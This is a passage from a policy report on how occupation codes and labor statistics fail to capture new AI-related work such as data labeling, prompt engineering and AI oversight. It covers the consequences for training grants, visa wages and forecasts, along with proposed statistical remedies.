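The choice of denominator changes the answer almost threefold, and neither version isolates losses from automation. The numerator is also doubtful because it relies on the even-spread assumption. For a different period, that assumption gave nearly twice the share of new work that Autor and colleagues found in people's written answers. If the 1990 to 2018 figure were too high by the same proportion, the two ratios would be about 1.6 and 0.6, and the evidence would not show whether new work had replaced what was lost. Esposito and Zhang call the historical figure an accounting exercise and do not present it as an estimate of AI's effect.

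### No pattern by exposure up to early 2026

Esposito and Zhang also looked for AI's effects in payroll data for 72 industries, from the end of 2022 to the first quarter of 2026. They gave each industry the average Eloundou exposure rating of the occupations it employed in May 2022. They compared job gains at new establishments with net changes at existing ones, adjusting for industry size and broad sector.

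| Outcome | Difference for an industry one standard deviation more exposed | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Job gains at new establishments | +0.24 | 1.91 |
| Net change at existing establishments | −1.09 | 1.85 |
| Total | −0.85 | 0.98 |

The figures are percentages of the industry's 2019 employment. None is clearly different from zero, but AI may still have had an effect, because the plausible values for the total range from a loss of about 2.8 percent to a gain of about 1.1 percent. In Esposito and Zhang's model, an efficiency gain that spreads over seven years lowers total hired hours by only 0.23 percent at the worst point. Esposito and Zhang acknowledge that payroll data couldn't distinguish this from no effect. The results do count against their scenario of a sudden gain, which would have cut hired hours by 4.6 percent at once.

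Comparing industries avoids some problems with occupation codes. An evaluator on a software company's payroll counts toward software employment whatever her occupation code. But the exposure scores still come from occupation codes and O*NET's task lists, and the payroll data leave out contractors. The comparison also misses job shifts between occupations within an industry.

Some studies that compare occupations have found larger differences. Esposito and Zhang cite Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who found a 16 percent relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. Missing codes could affect such a result. If some young people who would once have become junior programmers now rate AI-written code as contractors, a study like this would record fewer young programmers and no new job. Nobody seems to have measured how many people have made this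 move. It is unlikely to account for the whole decline, but employment in an occupation can fall without an equal fall in young people's overall employment.

### Does late recording exaggerate losses for years?

Esposito and Zhang use a simulation to support their claim that late recording overstates displacement for years. They took the model's path of hired hours and assumed that hours in new activities reached the statistics after an average delay of one, two or three years, while hours in existing products entered at once. The table shows two versions of the model, both with AI's efficiency gain spread over seven years. In one, existing products gradually sell more as they become cheaper to make. In the other, their output never grows.

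| Average delay | Lowest point, output grows gradually | Back to normal | Lowest point, output stays fixed | Back to normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.23% | Year 6.9 | −0.59% | Year 11.2 |
| 1 year | −0.60% | Year 7.7 | −1.24% | Year 10.7 |
| 2 years | −0.84% | Year 9.3 | −1.69% | Year 11.3 |
| 3 years | −0.99% | Year 11.7 | −1.99% | Year 12.2 |

Every delay makes the losses look larger. In a workforce the size of America's in 2018, about 160 million full-time equivalents, the first version with a three-year delay would show a loss of about 1.6 million full-time jobs when the true loss was about 370,000.

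How long the distortion lasts is less certain. In the version of the model with gradual growth, a three-year delay postpones the recorded recovery by almost five years. In the version with fixed output, the same delay postpones it by only one year, and a one-year delay makes the recovery look slightly earlier than it was. So whether statistics overstate displacement "for years" depends on the model's other assumptions as well as on the delay.

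The delays are also assumptions. Esposito and Zhang didn't estimate how long new work takes to reach payroll data, and the delay probably varies a great deal between kinds of work. A start-up's first employee should appear in the quarterly unemployment insurance records within months. A delay of one to three years is plausible only for work that starts with founders or contractors and moves onto payroll later. Some of the gap in the computing era may have been real, because new firms took time to grow, and better statistics would not have closed that part.

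Data on businesses without employees give the claim some support. Esposito and Zhang report that the number of these businesses rose by 1.56 million in 2024, while private payrolls grew by 0.89 million jobs. The Census Bureau published the 2024 figure late, in September 2026. At the average growth rate for 2012 to 2023, about 2.7 percent a year, the number would have risen by roughly 820,000, so the actual increase was about 740,000 larger than usual. Esposito and Zhang's conversion, which compares average receipts with average pay, makes that excess equivalent to about 620,000 payroll jobs, which is enough to matter. But most such businesses are part-time, and the count contains no evidence linking the increase to AI.

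Data labeling is more clearly connected to AI but is much smaller. Esposito and Zhang cite a New York Times report that one company paid about 30,000 contractors a total of more than $4 million a day, or about $133 each. If it paid that much every day of the year, the total would equal the pay of about 21,000 average payroll jobs. They estimate that the whole industry employs the equivalent of tens of thousands of full-time workers. Leaving all these workers out of the data would hardly change total employment, but it could badly distort the figures for a small clerical occupation.

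The simulation also treats the record of job losses as complete, but payroll data leave out a freelance translator who loses her clients to AI, just as they leave out a freelance rater who finds work because of it. If AI eliminated more contractor work than it created, payroll figures would understate the damage. Early evidence from freelance platforms suggests the opposite. According to a November 2026 report by OpenAI and the freelance marketplace Upwork, which Esposito and Zhang cite, customers still pay freelancers for tasks that AI could do, and AI-related projects have larger budgets than comparable ones. Both companies have a commercial interest in that finding, and work that customers no longer post on a platform is hard to count.

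Late recording is therefore a good reason to distrust early payroll figures on AI, but its size and duration are unknown. Researchers could measure the delay by linking contractors' tax forms to later payroll records to see how many contractors move onto payrolls, and how soon. Many data labelers may never do so because they label data alongside another job, so their labeling hours may never appear in the payroll figures.

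## Which policy decisions depend on these codes?

Officials use occupation codes to award training money, set minimum pay for foreign workers and publish job forecasts, although OMB designs the SOC only for statistics. A missing code can therefore keep a course from qualifying for grants or change the salary an employer has to offer, as well as bias estimates of AI's effect on jobs.

Most of the lists and figures behind these decisions are updated every year or two, but they still use occupations from the 2018 SOC. An update therefore does not help workers whose job has no code.

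| Decision | What officials consult | How often it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Which short courses qualify for Workforce Pell grants | Each state's list of high-skill, high-wage or in-demand occupations | At least every two years |
| The lowest salary for many foreign professionals | Wages by occupation and area | Every July |
| How widely an employer must advertise before sponsoring a foreign worker for permanent residence | The Department of Labor's list of professional occupations | Every July |
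| Which careers to recommend | The Bureau of Labor Statistics' ten-year projections | Every year |

### Training grants for "in-demand" jobs

Pell Grants help low-income undergraduates pay for college. Since July 1, 2026, students have been able to use them for job training that takes at least 8 but less than 15 weeks. Congress limited these "Workforce Pell" grants to courses that match high-skill, high-wage or in-demand industries or occupations, and governors decide which courses do. States have not always defined those terms, according to the National Governors Association's *Workforce Pell An Overview for Governors* (2026).

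The final rule, the Department of Education's *Accountability in Higher Education and Access through Demand-driven Workforce Pell* (2026), describes an in-demand occupation as one that has, or "is projected to have", enough positions to significantly affect the state, regional or local economy. It gives no minimum number of positions. Governors must publish their method for choosing occupations. When they approve a course, they must also report the SOC codes of the jobs it prepares students for.

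Suppose a community college designs a ten-week course in evaluating AI output. If the governor's staff classify the job as data entry, they will find that the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects employment to fall 26 percent, and they may well reject the course. If they choose the residual clerical category, the figures will mostly describe other clerks. They could instead approve the course based on its industry, since the definition also covers industries with a "potential impact" on the economy. The lack of a code for this job therefore makes approval harder but doesn't prevent it.

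One commenter warned the Department of Education about "static or outdated labor market projections". The Department replied that the law sets the definition. It told another commenter that governors would decide whether AI training served an in-demand occupation.

A course that provides the classroom part of a registered apprenticeship automatically passes the tests for in-demand work and employers' hiring needs. The Office of Apprenticeship approved "Prompt Engineer" as an apprenticeship occupation in 2024, so a college could use that approval for a prompt engineering course instead of persuading a governor that the job is in demand.

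New courses also have to wait for grants. A course must have met the length rules for 12 months before the college applies, and the governor must certify that it met the state's requirements for the previous 12 months. On a strict reading, an occupation that just missed a state's two-yearly review could wait two years to be listed, and a course that relied on the listing could wait another year for grants.

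The course must then show that at least 70 percent of its students complete it and at least 70 percent find jobs. For now, any job counts if the student holds it in the second quarter after leaving. Governors check this with administrative data such as employers' wage records, but freelancers don't appear in wage records. If 30 students finish the AI evaluation course and 25 find work, the true placement rate is 83 percent. If ten of the 25 are freelancers and the state checks only wage records, the recorded rate is 50 percent and the course fails.

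Codes will matter more from the 2029–30 academic year, when only jobs in the occupations that the course prepares students for, or in comparable high-skill, high-wage or in-demand ones, will count. A state will need to know each graduate's occupation, which most wage records don't include. If the college listed its course under the residual clerical code and the state coded the graduates as data entry keyers, their jobs might not count. The Secretary of Education can give a state that is making progress an extra year with the simpler test.

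The rule also limits a college's tuition to its graduates' median yearly earnings minus 150 percent of the poverty line for one person. At the 2025 poverty line of $15,650, median earnings would have to exceed $23,475 before the college could charge anything. Oxford Economics' market estimate implies that American annotators earned, at most, an average of $13,000 to $24,000 from the work in 2024. A course whose graduates earned only that much could charge at most about $500. Graduates with another job would raise the limit, even though the course had little to do with that pay.

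According to the New Mexico Higher Education Department's *Simplified Workforce Pell Final Rule*, a college whose course fails can't offer a "substantially similar" course for two years. A similar course is generally one in the same field of study with identical SOC codes. Blockchain engineers and probably many prompt engineers share the residual SOC code for computer occupations, so a failed blockchain course could block a prompt engineering course if the college had filed both under the same field.

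### Courses without a record, and courses without jobs

Separately from the Workforce Pell rule, Massachusetts law ties much of the state's job training money to placement rates. Brookings found that this makes it hard for a new course in advanced photonics manufacturing (making devices that use light, such as lasers) to qualify, because it has no placement record to compare with those of established courses such as nursing assistant training. Photonics has potential in the west of the state, which officials want to develop. A new SOC code wouldn't solve this, since the course would still have no graduates.

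Colleges can also move too early. Some started courses for technicians to maintain electric vehicle fleets, then closed or changed them when local jobs didn't appear. During the Obama administration's push for wind and solar power, federal money helped create more courses than the market needed, and some universities closed theirs when the money ended or graduates couldn't find work.

Prompt engineering could easily have gone the same way. The job was famous in 2023, but by spring 2025 employers rarely advertised the title. A one-year wait would have protected some students from taking a course based on headlines. Pell Grants have a lifetime limit equivalent to six school years, so students who use them to train for a job that never appears have less aid left.

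Data labeling is closer to the photonics case, since people already do the work but a new course would have no record. Colleges can sometimes act without a code. North Carolina's Wake Technical Community College is working with life sciences companies on a course for "biomechatronics technicians", who maintain automated equipment in drug factories and have no occupation of their own in the SOC. Brookings estimated from résumés and job advertisements that the number of people maintaining machines in drug manufacturing grew from about 26,000 in 2008 to 57,000 in 2025. But the life sciences companies are near the college and can explain what they need. Data labelers often work from home for distant platforms, so a college would struggle to find a local employer to consult.

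Some states make exceptions. Texas accepts petitions to add "essential" or "emerging" occupations to its high-demand list, and Utah gives extra weight to occupations concentrated in its priority industries.

### Visas and the prevailing wage

An employer who hires a foreign professional on an H-1B visa must pay at least the prevailing wage for the job. That wage usually comes from the government's yearly survey of employers, which gives wages by SOC code and area. The Department of Labor divides each occupation's wages into four levels, and the job's requirements determine which level applies.

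The choice of code can considerably change the salary an employer must pay. Suppose that in one city the second wage level is $120,000 for software developers and $105,000 for the residual computer category. An employer hiring a prompt engineer at that level would have to pay $15,000 more under the software developer code. The Department's guidance favors the better-paid occupation when a job combines two, so that code should apply to a prompt engineer who also writes software. The guidance is less useful for someone who only writes and tests instructions in English. The residual category's wage is also a poor measure of that person's market pay because it averages many unrelated jobs.

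Codes also affect a worker's chance of getting a visa. In December 2025 the Department of Homeland Security adopted a rule that gives better-paid workers more entries in the annual H-1B lottery, from one at the lowest wage level to four at the highest. For the lottery, the level depends on the salary offered. In the invented city, an offer of $110,000 would earn two entries under the residual code but only one under Software Developers, so the employer has a reason to prefer the vaguer code.

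Employers who sponsor a worker for permanent residence usually have to look for an American first, and they must advertise more widely if the occupation is professional. The Department of Labor's list of professional occupations uses O*NET-SOC codes. The Department published the current version in June 2026 and intends to review it every year, even when the underlying data haven't changed, according to the American Immigration Lawyers Association's notice *OFLC Publishes Updated Appendix A to the Preamble* (2026).

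These rules matter much less for data labelers, many of whom are contractors or live abroad and never apply for a visa. The visa system could also help researchers find out which codes employers choose for prompt engineers because, as Beech notes, the government publishes job titles, occupation codes, wages and work locations from employers' applications. These data cover only jobs for which employers sought foreign workers.

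### A forecast that changed in a year

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' projections are an obvious source for a governor who needs to know which occupations will grow, but they can change a great deal between editions. In August 2025 the Bureau projected that employment of nuclear technicians would fall by 8 percent from 2024 to 2034, and a year later it projected growth of 1 percent from 2025 to 2035.

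Investment in advanced reactors reached a record in 2025, and Google and Amazon signed deals for small reactors to power data centers. Advertisements for nuclear technicians rose by about 68 percent that year. Brookings considers the advertisements an earlier and probably more accurate signal than the first projection. That seems fair about the direction, but growth of 1 percent over ten years is very little. Forecasts from outside the government can be worse. In 2017 an OECD report projected that driverless trucks would eliminate more than 4 million driving jobs in the United States and Europe by 2030, but losses on that scale have not occurred so far.

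Nuclear technicians had their own code throughout, so the Bureau could correct its projection within a year. It can't do the same for data labelers because it has no separate projection for them. Even if they gain a code in 2028, the Bureau would at first have no past data on the occupation to project from.

### The AI Workforce Research Hub

In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told the Department of Labor to set up an AI Workforce Research Hub. The Department is to work with the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis on regular studies of AI's effect on workers and on scenarios for different levels of impact. The results are meant to guide workforce and education policy.

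The Department of Labor's *The Trump Administration’s AI Action Plan is bringing agility to America’s workforce* gave January, presumably January 2026, as the planned launch date for the AI workforce hub. In late April 2026, the Department's chief innovation officer, Taylor Stockton, said the hub would launch in "the coming months", according to FedScoop's *Labor Department nears launch of AI workforce hub* (2026). He hoped it would become the "central source of truth" on how AI affects work. In September, Brookings still described the Department as setting up the hub, which does not seem to have launched by early December.

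The hub could avoid some of the problems with occupation codes because it will also use company data. The Department has been seeking agreements with technology firms and other large companies, according to The Conference Board's *The Department of Labor and AI Data Sharing*. A company knows its workers' job titles and can often find out what they do. A company that uses contractors to check AI output also knows what it pays for that work, though perhaps not how many people do it.

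However, analysts will need a common list of occupations to combine these records with government surveys, and the SOC is the obvious choice. If a company reported 500 "AI quality raters," analysts might put them in a residual category. Keeping the original titles would preserve the detail, but two companies may use different titles for the same job.

The Conference Board warns that because participation is voluntary, companies that have cut many jobs may decline to share data, and that even good records may not reveal whether AI was the main cause of a layoff. A bill before Congress, the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, would instead require the companies it covers to report layoffs, hiring, unfilled positions and retraining that result substantially from AI. These reports might record new AI jobs as well as losses, depending on how companies describe the people they hire.

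States can act on occupation data too. California launched a tracker that follows unemployment claims by workers in occupations highly exposed to AI. Its initial data showed no evidence of a statewide rise, according to CBS News' *California launches tool to track whether AI is costing workers jobs*. The tracker provides useful evidence about employees but would probably miss a freelance rater who lost her work.

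### Human oversight under the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that help choose job applicants or decide who gets a loan. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, override its output and stop it, and they must guard against trusting it automatically. Organizations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it.

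An amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026, postponed these duties to December 2, 2027, for uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2, 2028, for AI in products already subject to EU safety law, such as medical devices. The National Law Review reported the new dates in July 2026 in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

Occupational statistics could not show how many people oversee AI. ISCO still classifies a recruiter who checks an AI ranking of applicants as a recruiter, and a radiologist who reviews an AI diagnosis as a doctor. A new code for "AI overseer" would cover only people who do little else. Eurostat asks businesses every year whether they use AI, but a business that answers yes could have one overseer or hundreds.

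Even a special survey would need a careful definition of "overseer". If 200 loan officers at a bank can reject an AI system's recommendation and one compliance manager is formally responsible for the system, the bank could report one overseer, 200 or 201. The Act sets no general number of overseers per system or per thousand decisions, so the bank's legal duties don't determine the count.

Training is at least as hard to measure. The Act requires overseers to have suitable training but doesn't create a standard course, license or certificate that statisticians could count. Some organizations, including public bodies, must describe their oversight arrangements when they assess how the system affects people's rights. Regulators could use these assessments to see how particular employers organize the work, but the assessments don't cover every overseer.

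Regulators can still enforce the rule by inspecting individual organizations. They will find it harder to tell whether Europe has enough trained people to do the work, or whether employers are giving overseers so many cases that they approve almost everything. The ILO plans to present the next ISCO in 2028, so the duties for hiring and credit systems will take effect while the 2008 version is still in use.

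### Rules on data workers' conditions

Campaigns to improve data workers' pay have a similar problem, because there are official wage figures for home health aides but not for people who rate chatbot answers. The Communications Workers of America can publish workers' accounts and its own surveys, and companies can cite better-paid contributors, but neither side has an official average to cite. The government's survey of workplace injuries and illnesses also sorts cases by SOC occupation, so it can't be used to tell whether raters who read distressing material become ill more often than other clerical workers.

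Governments can regulate new kinds of AI work without giving them an occupation code, by writing rules for platforms. The EU's Platform Work Directive, which member states had to put into national law by December 2, 2026, covers online work as well as jobs such as food delivery. Platforms must tell the authorities how many people regularly work through them, under what kind of contract, and their average hours and income. For a platform that offers only data labeling, the reported number of workers would be close to a count of its regular labelers in the country.

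This could become better evidence on labelers than any current occupational survey. But a platform that mixes labeling with translation or design could report one total for all three kinds of work, and a person with accounts on three platforms could be counted three times. The directive doesn't cover work done outside the EU, so labelers in Nairobi who train models for European companies won't appear. Raters on an ordinary contractor's payroll, such as Rachael Sawyer at GlobalLogic, would also fall outside it if the contractor isn't a platform.

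Brookings warns that if governments don't provide clearer information about emerging industries, advocacy and industry groups will publish reports with their own agendas. Scale AI, an interested party, has already used the Oxford Economics report to supply figures where official ones were missing.

### Should governments wait for better evidence?

In 2025 and 2026, researchers and officials disagreed about how much evidence governments need before they act on AI. In a 2025 *Science* article, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues called for policy that is based on scientific evidence and helps produce it. They wanted developers to disclose more about their safety practices and outside researchers to have legal protection when testing models. Stockton made a similar case for labor policy when he contrasted the hub's "empirical evidence" with speculation about what AI may do.

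Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell warn in a 2025 paper, *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, that demanding too much evidence can make governments neglect serious risks. They cite the tobacco industry in the 1960s and the fossil fuel industry in the 1980s, which called for more evidence to delay regulation. They still want evidence, and they list 15 goals for regulation that would help governments find and study risks. They and Bommasani's group agree on much of what governments should find out, but the harder question is what to do while the evidence is missing.

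The same disagreement appears in labor policy. Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation*, published in November 2026, calls uncertainty about the pace of job losses "no excuse" for failing to help workers now. Senators Jim Banks, Maggie Hassan and two colleagues introduced the *AI Workforce PREPARE Act* to improve forecasts and supply better data for training in in-demand occupations. Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts* (2026) reported experts' view that the biggest effect may be changes in people's tasks rather than mass unemployment. Occupation codes are particularly poor at recording changes in tasks.

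Lawmakers who insisted on official occupational figures before making rules for data labelers would probably have to wait until 2032, and could have to wait until 2042 if OMB leaves labelers out of the 2028 SOC. According to GovAI's *Understanding AI's Labor Market Impacts*, several leading AI developers and some economists warn of large effects on employment within one to five years. Under those conditions, waiting for official figures effectively means not acting, even if nobody intends to delay. People who want policy to follow evidence would therefore have to accept less complete sources, such as company records, platform reports and special surveys.

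Governments that act early may never learn whether a rule worked. Suppose a state set a minimum hourly rate for data labelers in 2027. Companies might say it had destroyed jobs, and unions might say it had raised pay, but there would be no official figures from 2026 to check either claim. The state could reduce this problem by requiring companies to report hours and pay before the rate took effect.

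The case for waiting also depends on the policy. Grants for a particular job can do harm if the job disappears, so it makes sense to ask for evidence of demand first. Help that doesn't depend on occupation carries less of this risk. For example, extending unemployment benefits to independent contractors would cover both a translator who lost her clients to AI and a rater whose platform stopped offering work, without an official having to decide which code either belonged under.

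In December 2026 a task force organized by the Special Competitive Studies Project and Nvidia made 19 recommendations on AI and work, including some on labor data. It wanted governments, companies and others to design or implement them within 12 to 24 months, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. AI Task Force Urges Action*. Even the later deadline, December 2028, is about three years before the Bureau of Labor Statistics is likely to publish a separate estimate for any occupation that the next SOC adds.

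## Could classifications be revised faster, and what would that cost?

OMB could revise the SOC more often than every ten years. China's labor ministry adds occupations every year, but it does not seem to publish employment figures for them. American agencies do, and frequent changes to the codes would damage those figures. Most remedies proposed in 2026 therefore keep the existing codes and would instead add job titles, record occupations in payroll data or ask survey respondents about AI.

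### The case for revising slowly

Official statistics are slow partly because, as Brookings points out, statistical agencies value consistency and reliability over keeping up with each new trend. An economist who wants to know whether AI is reducing the number of proofreaders needs figures for the same group of workers before and after ChatGPT. If OMB had moved some of those workers to a new code in 2024, the official count of proofreaders would have fallen that year for a reason unrelated to AI.

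Frequent revisions would do the most harm to the yearly employer survey. Each estimate combines three years of data, so after the last revision the survey needed two years of hybrid figures that mixed the old and new lists. If an occupation's definition changed at every revision, it would have separate figures in eight years out of ten with a revision every ten years, and in six out of ten with one every five years. With a revision every two years, it would never have them, because every estimate would mix two lists.

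A revision can break data series only for the occupations it changes, which were a minority in 2010. Whether a series breaks also depends on how the workers were classified before. If OMB took a new occupation entirely out of one residual category, economists could continue the old series by adding the new occupation's figure to that of the remaining category. They could not do that for workers spread over several codes, as solar installers were and data labelers probably are, so adding a code for labelers would be among the more disruptive changes.

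Small categories also produce unreliable estimates. A new code would not add anyone to a survey's sample, so the Current Population Survey would still find only about 25 active labelers a month. Publishing figures for small categories can breach confidentiality too. If two contractors employed all 900 raters in a city and the Bureau published that total, each firm could subtract its own staff and learn how many the other employed. Agencies have to withhold or blur such figures.

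The Census Bureau may now have fewer ways to do that. In the first half of 2026, the Commerce Department restricted the privacy methods that the Bureau had used for some time, according to *2026 Midyear Update*, a report for the American Statistical Association (Pierson, Bowen and colleagues, 2026).

Survey respondents also have to describe their work in words that lead a coder to the right category. If the people who do a job disagree about what to call it, a code for it will cover an arbitrary subset of them. After a revision, agencies must train clerks, update indexes and publish tables that convert old codes into new ones, and states must redo their lists of in-demand occupations.

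Nobody seems to have published a careful estimate of what faster revision would cost. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that updating the Standard Occupational Classification and testing new codes would cost from $500,000 to more than $10 million over two years. It based that range on the usual cost of writing a regulation, so the figures are only a rough guide.

Finally, a code is hard to withdraw. If OMB had added occupations every year, prompt engineering would have been an obvious choice in 2023. Two years later, when employers rarely advertised the title, OMB would have had to keep a nearly empty category or merge it into another, which would have interrupted the data series a second time.

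These are strong arguments against revising the whole list every year or two, but weaker ones against adding a few codes mid-decade, particularly codes taken from a single residual category. A stable list also does not guarantee stable figures. The Census Bureau's residual category for clerical workers jumped in 2024 because coding procedures changed, even though the classification stayed the same.

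### Fewer people to do the work

The agencies that would make these changes have lost about a fifth of their staff, according to Pierson and colleagues. The figures count everyone on the payroll, including part-time workers.

| Agency | End of fiscal year 2024 | July 1, 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bureau of Labor Statistics | 2,321 | 1,846 | −20.5% |
| Census Bureau | 13,232 | 10,683 | −19.3% |

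Both agencies advertised dozens of jobs in the spring of 2026, and the Census Bureau had 82 more people in July than in June. But hiring is slow, and new staff can't immediately replace people who spent decades learning how a survey works. Most agencies still release their main statistics on schedule, though sometimes with less detail for subcategories or local areas, and measuring a new occupation requires detailed statistics.

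Money is also short. Eight of the 13 main statistical agencies have lost at least 18 percent of their purchasing power since 2009. For fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026, the administration asked Congress for substantial cuts at most of the 13, with preparations for the 2030 census as the main exception. It also proposed moving the Bureau of Labor Statistics to the Commerce Department, which already houses the Census Bureau. The move might eventually help the two agencies coordinate their occupation codes, but it would take up managers' time just as both have to adopt the 2028 SOC.

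The administration has put statisticians at OMB in a new employment category that makes them easier to fire. Losing experienced people could delay the SOC revision further.

With fewer staff, the agencies have to choose between remedies, and each remedy helps different workers.

| Remedy | Who would benefit most | Who would still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| A new SOC code | Data labelers | Freelancers in the employer survey |
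| More frequent updates to job titles | Data labelers, who would share one existing code | Anyone who needs a separate figure |
| An experimental series from advertisements | Prompt engineers and other advertised jobs | Labelers who sign up directly on platforms |
| Occupations in payroll records | Raters employed by contractors | Freelancers |
| Questions about time use and AI | People who supervise AI as part of another job | Data labelers, who are too few in the sample |

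None of these would count a labeler in Nairobi who works for an American company.

### Updating titles, tasks and ISCO

The cheapest remedy is to update job titles more often. O*NET's staff have shown that this is possible on a large scale. They updated the titles for 14 occupations in December 2025, using suggestions from users, and for 635 two months later, using employers' advertisements, according to O*NET's *What's New* (2026). The SOC Policy Committee could collect candidate titles for its own index in the same way instead of waiting for people to email them.

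However, the SOC's index is stricter than O*NET's list, so someone would have to judge every ambiguous title, including "AI trainer". An index update also causes a small break in the data series, as the data science titles did in the 2020 data.

Task lists take longer to update than titles because O*NET relies on workers and experts to describe each job. In August 2026 it published new data from them for 208 occupations, including newly emerging tasks for 49. It has such data for 912 occupations, so updating them all at one such release a year would take more than four years. Stanford's TaskNet process might be quicker, but its lists matched only 75 percent of O*NET's tasks for the six occupations, according to EconoTimes.

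On June 9, 2026, the Department of Labor asked the public for ideas on modernizing O*NET and making its data more timely, more detailed and easier to connect with other systems (Department of Labor, *Modernizing Federal Workforce Information Tools*, 2026). The request only sought information and promised no contracts or grants. Comments closed on August 10, and the Department does not seem to have announced any decisions since.

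Some daily users of O*NET want the Department to be careful. The National Career Development Association (2026), which represents more than 7,000 career counselors and similar professionals, supports using job advertisements and AI classification, but only as a supplement to surveys and expert judgment. It asks that all data be labeled with their source, date, method and confidence level. These labels would let O*NET list a new task quickly and mark it as provisional, which seems a sensible compromise.

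O*NET staff can also add whole occupations. According to O*NET's *Supporting Statement A*, they have already added new and emerging ones in fast-growing sectors to those they took from the SOC. A separate entry for data labelers would give them their own task list, so economists would no longer have to use data entry keyers' exposure score for them. Surveys would still count labelers under whichever SOC code the entry belonged to.

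The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which handles hiring rules for federal workers, began the first cycle of a rolling review of more than 600 job categories in November 2026, according to Federal News Network's *OPM launches first cycle of governmentwide job series review* (2026). Reviewing part of the list at a time spreads out the work. OMB could do the same with the SOC, starting with computer and clerical occupations. But OPM classifies one employer's staff, while the SOC has to work for every employer and for people who describe their own jobs in a few words.

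Before it presents the next ISCO, the ILO could also settle where data labelers belong by naming them in its guidance for either data entry clerks or coding and proofreading clerks. This would take little work and would not disrupt any data series outside those two groups, but the ILO does not seem to have done it.

The conference paper *Official Statistics in the AI Era* proposes supplementing ISCO-08 with an "AI-Readiness and Skills Module" in national labor force surveys, while keeping the existing occupation codes. The module would track changes in skills, tasks and technology use among different groups of people. It could show, for example, that translators in two countries now spend more time correcting machine drafts. It would not count data labelers, and every country would have to find money and survey time for the questions. The module was still a proposal in May 2026.

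For labelers outside the United States, changes to ISCO matter more than anything American agencies do, provided that their own countries' surveys reach them.

### An experimental series for new jobs

Brookings suggests that the Bureau of Labor Statistics or the Census Bureau publish an experimental series on "frontier jobs", its term for jobs that new technologies create. The agencies would use the job advertisements they already collect. They similarly publish experimental inflation measures, based on private companies' data, beside the official ones.

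Labeling a series experimental lets an agency track job titles that may soon fade. An agency could have started an experimental series on prompt engineers in 2023 and ended it in 2025 without changing any official employment figure. Users would also know from the label not to base a training grant or a legal wage on the series.

Ghost jobs would distort a series based on online job listings. One 2024 analysis put them at between 18 and 22 percent of listings, according to Beech. A constant share would inflate the level of the series but leave the trend about right. The share probably changes for fashionable new job titles, though, and those are the titles for which the series would matter most. Many data labelers also never answer a job advertisement, so the series could easily show a boom in AI engineers and miss the larger number of people who rate chatbots' answers.

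A special series is also easy to cancel. The Bureau of Labor Statistics once had $8 million a year to measure "green" jobs, but the work stopped when automatic budget cuts hit, according to the Federation of American Scientists, which wants the program restored. A frontier jobs series could be cut the same way, and a series that stops after a few years can't show how an occupation developed. No agency seems to have taken up the frontier jobs idea by early December 2026.

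### Occupations in payroll records

A more ambitious proposal would create "enhanced wage records" by adding each worker's occupation, hours and place of work to the quarterly wage records that employers already send to their states. Most states don't require these details.

*Improving Federal Survey Data Collection on AI's Workforce Impacts* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) favors collecting occupation data through payroll records over adding it to the Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey (JOLTS), the monthly survey of hiring and departures, as a group of senators had suggested. JOLTS samples roughly 16,000 workplaces, and only 7,000 to 8,000 businesses complete it each month. Asking them about each new hire's occupation and pay would take more of their time, and more of them might stop answering. Payroll records would cover far more workers in small occupations and let researchers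 follow workers from one job to the next.

The records would help most with workers like Rachael Sawyer, if her employer reports her as an employee. A quarterly count could show within months that a contractor had hired 2,000 raters or laid them off. The Census Bureau's data from these records now lag by four to six months, so they are much more timely than the employer survey's three-year average.

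Much depends on whether states collect only SOC codes or job titles as well. If a contractor codes its 2,000 raters as Data Entry Keyers, the records have the same flaw as the existing surveys. If it also reports the title "generalist rater," analysts can find those workers later, whatever code they had. Titles are messier than codes, but they would let researchers extend a new occupation's figures back to years before it had a code, which no current source does well.

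The federal government can't simply order this change, because states run the records. The Foundation for American Innovation lists three options: a federal law requiring states to collect the fields, money to modernize their computer systems, and a model law that states could adopt voluntarily. A House Appropriations Committee draft for fiscal year 2027 takes the smaller step of recommending that the Department of Labor write common data standards for the states. Standards are more urgent now that some states have started adding occupations, because without them each state could record occupations differently.

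Businesses would pay part of the cost because they would have to match their payroll titles to occupation codes. The records would still leave out independent contractors, so adding occupations would improve the count of employees far more than the count of freelance AI workers.

### Asking people and businesses about AI

Occupation codes contain little information about AI supervision, so asking people how they spend their day is more promising. On July 10, 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) proposed adding AI questions to the American Time Use Survey, in which people report everything they did over 24 hours. The comment period ended on September 8.

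The questions cover whether people have used AI tools, what they use them for, how use varies between groups and occupations, and how it relates to time spent on work, housework, study and leisure. The Bureau plans to ask them for two years from January 2027, but still needed OMB's approval in July, according to FedScoop's *Labor seeks public feedback ahead of nationwide AI survey launch* (2026). The survey would be the first federal one to connect a person's use of AI with a detailed record of their day.

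The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects a small sample of 8,520 respondents a year. If about 275 million people in the country are 15 or older, each respondent represents roughly 32,000 of them. A year's sample would include about 50 software developers and six data labelers. Two years of answers might show how office workers in general use AI, but not how the work of proofreaders or radiologists is changing.

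It may also be hard to distinguish supervising AI from using it. A lawyer who asks a chatbot for a draft and corrects it would say that she used AI. A loan officer who reviews an automated recommendation may not think of the system as AI, although his work is closer than hers to human oversight under the EU's AI Act. Separating the two would require asking directly about checking AI output.

The time-use questions are also temporary. When asked earlier for a larger survey, the Bureau of Labor Statistics said that budget constraints made it unfeasible. It pointed instead to modules, sets of extra questions that a sponsor can add for a limited time. A module on leave and flexible work ran in 2017–18 and again in 2024–25. If the AI module followed that pattern, there would be figures for 2027 and 2028 and then perhaps a long gap.

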